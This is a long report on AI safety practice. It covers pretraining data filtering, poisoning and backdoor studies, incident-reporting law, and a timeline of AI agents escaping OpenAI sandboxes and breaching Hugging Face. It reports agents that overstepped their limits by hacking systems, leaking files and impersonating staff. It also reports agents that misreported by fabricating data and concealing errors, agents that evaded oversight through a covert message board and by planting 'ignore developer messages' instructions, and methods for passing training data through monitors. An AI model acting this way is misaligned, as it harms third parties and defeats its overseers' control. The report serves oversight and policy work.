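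3. A small AI classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, scored the documents that the blocklist had flagged. The filter removed those above a threshold.

The classifier is meant to keep harmless text that the blocklist flags, such as a hospital's handwashing advice that mentions pathogens. In the data for the final phase of training, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier cleared nearly half of them, so the filter removed 4.96% overall.

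The average cost per document and the share of dangerous documents caught are

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2, \qquad R = r_1 r_2$$

where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the costs of the blocklist and the classifier per document, *e* is the share of documents that the blocklist flags, *r*<sub>1</sub> is the share of dangerous documents that it flags, and *r*<sub>2</sub> is the share of those that the classifier then removes. With *e* at 8.42%, the classifier has to score only about one document in twelve. The drawback is that nothing re-examines a document the blocklist missed. If each stage catches 95%, the two together catch about 90%.

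### How much dangerous knowledge filtering removes

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the original data. They replaced the text they removed, so every model trained on the same amount. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice biology questions that experts had written as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They therefore discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version that scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives.

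On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as a model treated with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a trained model's processing of harmful topics. Filtering caused no apparent decline in unrelated abilities.

The main advantage of filtering was that it was hard to undo. When the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, the models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards typically failed within several hundred steps. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models none of the missing biology.

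The computing cost is still a small barrier. Retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $140 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. Good data would cost an attacker more, since the datasets and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make. But an attacker can also skip retraining and paste a scientific paper into the prompt. The filtered models used information supplied this way quite well, and none of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

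This weakness could be useful for a model that stays on a company's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model consult a database of the missing knowledge when it serves trusted users, but not when it serves anyone else. That would fit well with tiered access.

Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company describes the result as a 33% reduction, which is relative to chance:

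$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

The model answered about 29 fewer questions correctly out of every 1,000. Its score was not much above chance to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about models that know a lot.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium", with no figure |
| Share removed | 8.42% of documents in the main dataset (strictest filter) | Not published |
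| Computing cost | Classifier: 0.83% of training computation | Not published |
| Dangerous knowledge | Chance level with the alternatives hidden, a smaller fall on multiple choice | Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% |
| General ability | No observed decline | No significant decline at the chosen threshold |
| Retraining | Substantial resistance for 10,000 steps | Not tested |

Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers. The best, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they used a much smaller model that scored nearly as well. They then had the better classifier recheck what the smaller one flagged, but a model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the synthetic documents they had used to grade the classifiers did not resemble real training data. A developer therefore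 has to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether a filter works, because the classifier's test score is not enough to judge it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This preserved more useful ability than removing documents did for the same reduction in medical knowledge, and it became more effective as models grew. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, learning medicine to a given level took about 7,000 times as much computing as it would have without filtering. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. Larger models might also piece together dangerous knowledge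 from individually harmless documents.

Some developers of biological models already filter their training data, though it is not yet known whether the findings on language models carry over to these models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of the genome model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. The makers of the protein model ESM3-open left out many viral proteins.

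### Text about misbehaving AI

Chen and colleagues also suggested filtering out papers that describe how an AI could deceive people. The worry is that a model trained on decades of stories about treacherous machines will act like those machines.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One trained on ordinary data. Another trained on the same data after a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, discarding 9.3% of the main dataset. The other two trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

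They gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers kept the rest separate to see whether any effect carried over. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action before post-training:

| Training data | Scenarios like the added documents | Separate scenarios |
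|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples make models behave badly, because random choice would give 50% and the separate scenarios showed no rise. The reductions are much more convincing. Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and it also worked on scenarios that the added documents did not cover.

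Post-training reduced these differences without eliminating them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. If so, a company that removed every story about rogue AI could make that later training harder.

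Training on the good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues could afford only one run of each kind, so chance may explain part of the drop. The scenarios measure which option a model picks, and a model could learn that the good option is the expected answer without behaving well as an agent. These models were too weak to test as agents.

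The results fit a proposal by O'Brien and colleagues that filtering works better on precise knowledge than on tendencies such as rudeness or deceit. Precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing them leaves a real gap in what the model knows. Tendencies do not need precise knowledge, and a model may have to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. Filtering out toxic text has sometimes produced models that were easier to trick. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made filtering one of four steps in building safety into a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues found, however, that filtered models from that project did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones.

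### Poisoned documents

People can also deliberately plant harmful material in training data. One aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack needed about the same number of poisoned documents across model sizes. They trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.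 For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. But the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. In one experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor, but slowly and unevenly.

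Even a very low percentage of bad documents in a training set can be harmful, and spot checks are unlikely to find them. If about 1.6 in every million documents are poisoned, a person who reads 10,000 at random has less than a 2% chance of finding any.

A filter still makes the attacker work harder. If 250 documents have to survive and the filter catches a share *r* of them, the attacker must plant

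$$N = \frac{250}{1-r}$$

To get 250 poisoned documents past a filter, an attacker would have to post about 2,500 if the filter catches 90% of them, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. Someone posting 25,000 documents is easier to notice than someone posting 250, so filtering works better when developers also control where their data comes from. Nobody has shown that 250 is also the number needed to poison today's leading models, which are much larger than the 13-billion-parameter models tested.

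### Harm that passes the screen

All this assumes that bad data looks bad to a good enough classifier. Several results from 2026 undermine that assumption, at least for behaviour.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor much like Anthropic's own but still make a small model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. It had an advantage because it could practise against the monitor, which an outsider normally could not do, and Anthropic also has other defences. Still, the experiment shows that unsafe data can pass a monitor, and the examples it produced could help improve later monitors.

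Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a hidden fault. In a harmless demonstration, a model trained only on number lists from a German-speaking model never answered in German. When the researchers mixed many ordinary number lists into the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time, but only if the prompt contained a name that had accompanied the German-speaking model's lists.

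Their explanation is that the model learns from the contrast what to associate with the behaviour. If every training example has both the name and the task, the model can't separate the two. With clean examples of the same task without the name, it can learn that the name is the trigger. Unrelated clean data mostly had much weaker effects, or none.

The same thing happened with misalignment. A model trained on examples of reward hacking gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when given the instruction that had accompanied those examples. Adding clean examples to the training data raised that rate to 15.7%, but barely changed the rate under a normal instruction. A company that tested the suspect data by itself, or tested the model only with normal instructions, would probably have missed the problem. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only small language models, on data they built for the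 purpose, so how often this happens by accident is unknown.

Bad behavior also survives filtering without an attacker. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a model trained on records of an agent behaving badly leaked information in 24.9% of tests. Removing all the harmful actions from the records only lowered the rate to 24.6%, while a model trained on records that were benign from the start leaked in 15.5% of tests. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar failure when a misaligned teacher model guided a student's training. Misalignment was 39.6% when the student's visibly misaligned outputs were discarded and 39.3% when they were kept.

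Google's developers fine-tune Gemini on example answers from a teacher model. Google DeepMind researchers found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and these answers. Engels and Nanda (2026) later found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that, for some prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with a different teacher's removed Gemini's tendency to blackmail in a contrived test, but deleting the same prompts and answers did not. Choosing a better teacher may therefore improve safety more than filtering a poor teacher's answers.

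### What filtering costs, and for whom

The 0.83% figure includes only the classifier's arithmetic. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 chip-hours to train each model of the same size, so filtering used about 14% as much machine time as training one model. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, filtering would cost $7,200 and training one model about $50,000.

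A leading developer pays proportionally less for filtering. The cost of filtering depends on the amount of text, while the cost of training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model. If the data stays the same and the model is ten times as large, filtering's share of the cost falls to about a tenth of what it was.

Testing the filter costs far more than running it, because each test means training one model with the filter and another without. Experts also have to decide what counts as dangerous. Developing a filter for dangerous knowledge therefore took research, but copying it is now fairly cheap because O'Brien and colleagues released their code. Filtering for misalignment is still at the research stage.

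Developers also have a commercial reason to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful, a language model can perform best with no quality filter. A safety filter that discards 8% of documents may therefore reduce performance more when text is scarce than when it is abundant.

Several leading developers have said they filter for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. A grant to help these companies filter would probably achieve little. Independent tests on larger models would be more useful, as would help for developers who release their models' weights.

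A hospital or bank that adapts someone else's model can choose one whose developer cleaned the pretraining data. Its own data is much easier to manage. In a few days, an engineer could remove duplicates from 20,000 customer conversations, mask card numbers and set aside test examples. Screening the conversations with an AI model would cost $200, assuming one cent each. The screen might miss a subtle fault, so the firm should also test the finished model, including with names, templates and instructions from its training data.

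## Incident reporting

Logs, limits, defaults and clean data mainly protect the company that adopts them and its users. An incident report can also protect companies that have not yet had the same accident, but only if people act on it.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), material from a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body, while information sharing means a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A company can notify the government promptly and still leave its competitors exposed to the same fault.

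### How a report reduces risk

Six things have to happen before one company's incident prevents another's:

1. Someone notices the incident. Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to CBS News. It announced this days after OpenAI disclosed a similar case.
2. Someone reports it. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew for weeks that its agents had filled an outside website with posts before the company said so publicly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.
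3. Investigators find the cause. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, it concentrated on a single week and left earlier incidents out of scope.
4. The company fixes the cause. Telling staff to be more careful is quicker than rebuilding a test environment, but less likely to work.
5. The company shares the lesson with others that run similar systems.
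6. Someone checks the fix. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies.

The share of incidents that get through all six steps is

$$P = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5\,p_6$$

where each *p* is the share that get through a step after getting through the ones before it. If every step works 80% of the time, only 26% of incidents lead to a tested fix elsewhere.

If companies notice only 20% of incidents and each of the other steps still works 80% of the time, the total falls to 6.6%. A law requiring companies to report every incident they notice would raise it to 8.2%. Doubling the share they notice would instead raise it to 13%. Funding for monitoring may therefore improve incident reporting more than a stricter duty to report.

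### Aviation

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called incident reporting "a proven safety mechanism" in 2024. Aviation is the usual example.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

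The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports. Analysts remove the names, pass on urgent hazards, and put selected reports in a public database.

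People who report incidents get limited immunity. The FAA will not fine them or suspend their licences for an inadvertent violation if they reported it within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

The TWA crash is good evidence that sharing a near miss could save lives, but it does not show how many lives the reporting system has saved since. US airlines have become far safer, but they also got better cockpit equipment, training and air traffic control over the same period. For example, after the TWA crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

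Serious accidents are also too rare to reveal a moderate effect quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change with the usual statistical test, researchers need roughly this many years of data from before it and the same number from after it:

$$T \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}$$

Here *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of accidents per year before and after the change. If reporting cut accidents from four a year to three, *T* would be about 55 years. If near misses were a hundred times as common and fell by the same proportion, *T* would be under seven months. This assumes that people keep reporting the same share of near misses, but a new reporting scheme is meant to change that share.

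### Health care

Hospitals have tried reporting on an even larger scale. England's national system was collecting around two million reports a year by the late 2010s.

Many incidents still go unreported. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm that care caused Medicare patients, partly because staff misunderstood what counted as harm. The hospitals made few changes to policy or practice after the reports they did receive. In 2015 Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey reviewed 43 studies of hospital reporting and found some evidence of improved procedures but little evidence of better outcomes for patients.

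These results do not show that reporting fails, because hospitals often introduce it along with other changes and counting reports can be misleading. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 errors a year and staff report 10% of them. After a safety campaign, it has 800 errors and staff report 25%. Reports have doubled from 100 to 200, although errors have fallen by a fifth.

An AI company could run a better test by introducing a reporting process in some teams several months before others, planting agreed faults in all of them, and counting how many faults lead to a working fix. This would cost little, and it would measure whether problems get reported and fixed instead of how many forms are filed.

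Incident reports have uses besides preventing a repeat. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions discovering new risks, evaluating safeguards and helping insurers estimate risk. These benefits make the value of one more report even harder to quantify.

### What the law requires

In March 2024, Dixon and Frase found no concerted US policy effort to collect reports of AI incidents and learn from them (*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*). Several governments have since introduced reporting duties, mostly for the companies that build the most capable models.

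California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A "critical safety incident" under the law is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

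Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition with a shorter deadline. They know of no breakout that has clearly met that definition.

| Rules | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
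| New York and Illinois, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | The same, by type of harm | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

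According to Zaheed Kara's September 2026 GovAI brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach, because nobody died and the attack did not disrupt critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

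A shorter deadline helps only if the definition of a reportable incident covers what happened. A company with 72 hours to report instead of 15 days would still not have to report that its agent broke into another firm's systems if nobody was hurt. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover OpenAI's recent incidents.

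### The US federal process

In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation, but its statement mentioned no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system that warns the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). By mid-November Michael was reporting progress on national standards.

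The more useful document may be the voluntary guidance that NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published the next day. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. Events that an attacker caused with a prompt injection belong in a different category.

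The guidance also defines near misses and sets up channels for sharing them with the three agencies. Companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before they restart the system. The guidance covers much more of the chain than the state laws do, but companies don't have to follow it.

### What companies disclosed in autumn 2026

OpenAI's September disclosures began with a discovery by outside researchers. A group led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German programmers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The group rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents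 took over a wiki* (2026).

On 16 September OpenAI published the framework along with six more incidents, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe:

- An unreleased model put instructions to ignore developer messages into summaries meant for its own later use. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
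- A model looked for leaked API keys on the code-sharing site GitHub, then fabricated the earnings data it could not get.
- Models twice uploaded task material to public websites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public sites, despite instructions to use only local files.

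Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case and appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. OpenAI says it will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. These deadlines are demanding, given that the earliest of its newly disclosed incidents dated from the previous October.

OpenAI will generally take longer to report complex cases involving third parties. Those third parties may need the information most urgently, because they could change their passwords while OpenAI investigates. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and setting a fixed deadline for that notice would be an easy improvement.

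The incidents that Anthropic itself disclosed in October included one in which a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

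OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal but waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. A 72-hour reporting deadline could have removed nearly all of that delay. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

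In another case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have removed only a small part of this delay, while better monitoring could have removed most of it.

Government testers have had incidents as well. In its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters.

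### Two accounts of one failed test

In October 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, for benchmark answers that were not there. They tried to break into its database and posed as real Epoch employees, giving their names and positions.

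Trajectory then switched the agents to a copy of the site on its own system. The agents twice realised that it was not the real site, found the real site's IP address and returned to it. Nobody was harmed, according to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026).

Trajectory and Epoch both published accounts on 13 November. Trajectory disclosed a gap in its oversight that arose when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get informed consent before a test, monitor it actively, and report fully afterwards.

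Neely argues that each organisation was honest because it knew the other would publish. He compares this with shipping and electricity, where insurers paid for safety records and tests long before governments regulated either industry. The incentive is plausible, but it only works if the victim notices the attack and can identify the culprit. Epoch could do this, but many small firms that find a strange database query in their logs could not. Neely concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open.

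### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation, published its brief two days after OpenAI's disclosures. GovAI argues that existing rules do not reliably lead companies to report incidents, have them independently investigated or share what they learn, and it makes seven recommendations.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | A harmless breakout can reveal the same fault as a deadly one |
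| Cover training, testing and internal use | Many of the autumn's incidents happened before release |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | A company may go easy on its own decisions |
| Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to it | Victims may not know whose agent attacked them |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Investigators can't examine deleted logs |
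| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | Lawyers may advise a company to wait |
| Require plans for fixes, follow them up and share the lessons | A report alone changes nothing |

The first two would make the most difference to what companies have to report, since most of the autumn's incidents fell outside the current definitions. Keeping data is probably the cheapest, since storing text costs little. Microsoft couldn't explain how hackers stole its signing key because it was missing the relevant records.

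Independent investigation is much more expensive. METR took no payment from OpenAI for examining the July breach, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, plus staff time. If 50 incidents a year needed the same amount, the credits alone would come to $20 million a year. Regulators would have to reserve full investigations for the worst cases. Accepting free credits from the company under investigation is also a poor long-term arrangement, so these investigations are a natural use for outside funding.

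Only the recommendation on tracing agents does much to help people notice incidents. If companies miss most of what their agents do wrong, even a law with all seven provisions would cover only a small share of it.

### Reporting by everyone else

Current US state laws concentrate on the companies that build the largest models. Matias and Zhang argue that this leaves out much of the risk, because a threshold based on the computing used to train a model is a poor guide to the risk posed by an agent built on it. They would look at how much the agent can do without supervision, where it runs and which tools it has.

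Matias and Zhang point to University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model cannot see what happens on other people's machines, so it has no incident to report, but a hospital or bank that runs the model might. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, with common standards and tools that make reports easy to file.

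Aviation supports Matias and Zhang's view, since its system takes reports from pilots and mechanics as well as from aircraft manufacturers. But a shop owner whose chatbot behaves oddly may not recognize a near miss the way a pilot usually can. Matias and Zhang also warn that models have incentives to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists lack reliable ways to prevent this. Investigators should therefore give less weight to an agent's own explanation than to the record of its commands.

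*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) is narrower. It proposes a legal requirement for incident reporting after deployment to counter national security threats, and treats the most advanced AI as a "security-critical" sector like civilian nuclear power and aviation. A government could adopt both approaches, with strict duties for a few developers and a simple voluntary form for everyone else. The form would be cheap to build, but no company has much reason to pay for it.

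### Costs and objections

Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, which records what engineers knew and when, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Aviation protects such reports and waives penalties for honest mistakes, but does not excuse crimes or accidents. These protections mainly reassure individuals, though, and an AI company also worries about lawsuits and losing customers.

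US policy on incident reporting is unsettled. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's site, reports that Trump's AI task force advised agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report incidents. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) similarly describes the task force as encouraging regulators not to crack down on companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. But The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the protection under discussion is for operators of critical infrastructure. If the relief extends to AI companies, it should depend on reporting early and fixing the fault. Otherwise a company could break the rules repeatedly and avoid punishment by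 reporting each violation.

Trivial reports are a practical problem because, like false alarms in monitoring, they add up quickly. If a company blocked 1,000 agent actions a day that might count as near misses, it would have nearly four times as many cases as the whole US aviation reporting system receives. The company could group similar cases automatically, investigate the worst, and check a random sample of the rest. Regulators would learn more from a monthly count by type than from 30,000 separate forms.

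Publishing a security flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. This is a good reason to tell the affected parties first and delay publishing the technical details, as OpenAI's framework allows, but a weaker reason to say nothing at all. Leading AI companies already have an agreement to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that details of its use were unclear. The 2015 law that protects US businesses when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026.

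Selective disclosure is harder to deal with because readers cannot see what a company leaves out. After Anthropic told Congress about its test intrusions, lawmakers had to ask a second time whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them, according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office.

Openness can also make a company look worse than its competitors. Anthropic discovered that it had run 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It then raised its assessment of the risk at the time of its February report from very low to low, and warned of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A company that had never checked its contractors' chats would not have found anything to correct. Companies have little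 reason to pay for searches for incidents they have missed, but outside funders could pay researchers to look for them, as the Nightingale Collective did on the German wiki.

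## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had some low-cost controls and could easily have added others, so the breach helps test whether such controls hold against capable models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and outside investigators published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

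### From May to July

The agents that carried out the attack were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes without direct internet access. It switched off several of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

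About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

The agents could install software without internet access because an internal package service fetched packages for them. They used the service to leave each other messages and then to get out of their environment.

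OpenAI traces the first signs to the spring. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent needed files from Google Drive it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service. Around that time, an internal team saw that agents were using the service as a message board and accessing the internet, which was forbidden.

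On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the service caused it to fail.

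The outage led to another alert on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and took the service offline. Over two days OpenAI removed the password that many of its research workloads shared, blocked the flaw and started a rebuilt service. Leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July an agent reached the internet again, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

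On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

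Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about other activity inside OpenAI led its staff to the agents' stored files, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

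### How each control failed

| Control | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | Absent until 5–6 July | Many research workloads shared one password for the package service |
| Network restrictions | Present, defeated | Agents had no direct internet access but got out through the package service |
| Patching | No help against unknown flaws; absent for one public flaw | Agents found new flaws in the package service, and on 19 July used a known Linux flaw |
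| Alerts | Present, not acted on adequately | Staff investigated the alert of 27 June but let the run continue |
| Authority to stop a run | Present but unused in June | Responders began stopping the tests on 19 July |

OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The June alert is the most instructive, because staff investigated it. They understood much of what was happening but made the wrong decision, so a better detector would not have helped. With a standing rule requiring staff to stop any run whose agents have moved beyond their sandbox, OpenAI would have lost a few days of test results.

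Stopping that run might not have prevented the July attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from new runs, and OpenAI had trained the research model while agents had access to the earlier message board and the internet. But stopping the run would have given staff time to work out what the message board was before they launched tens of thousands of new agents.

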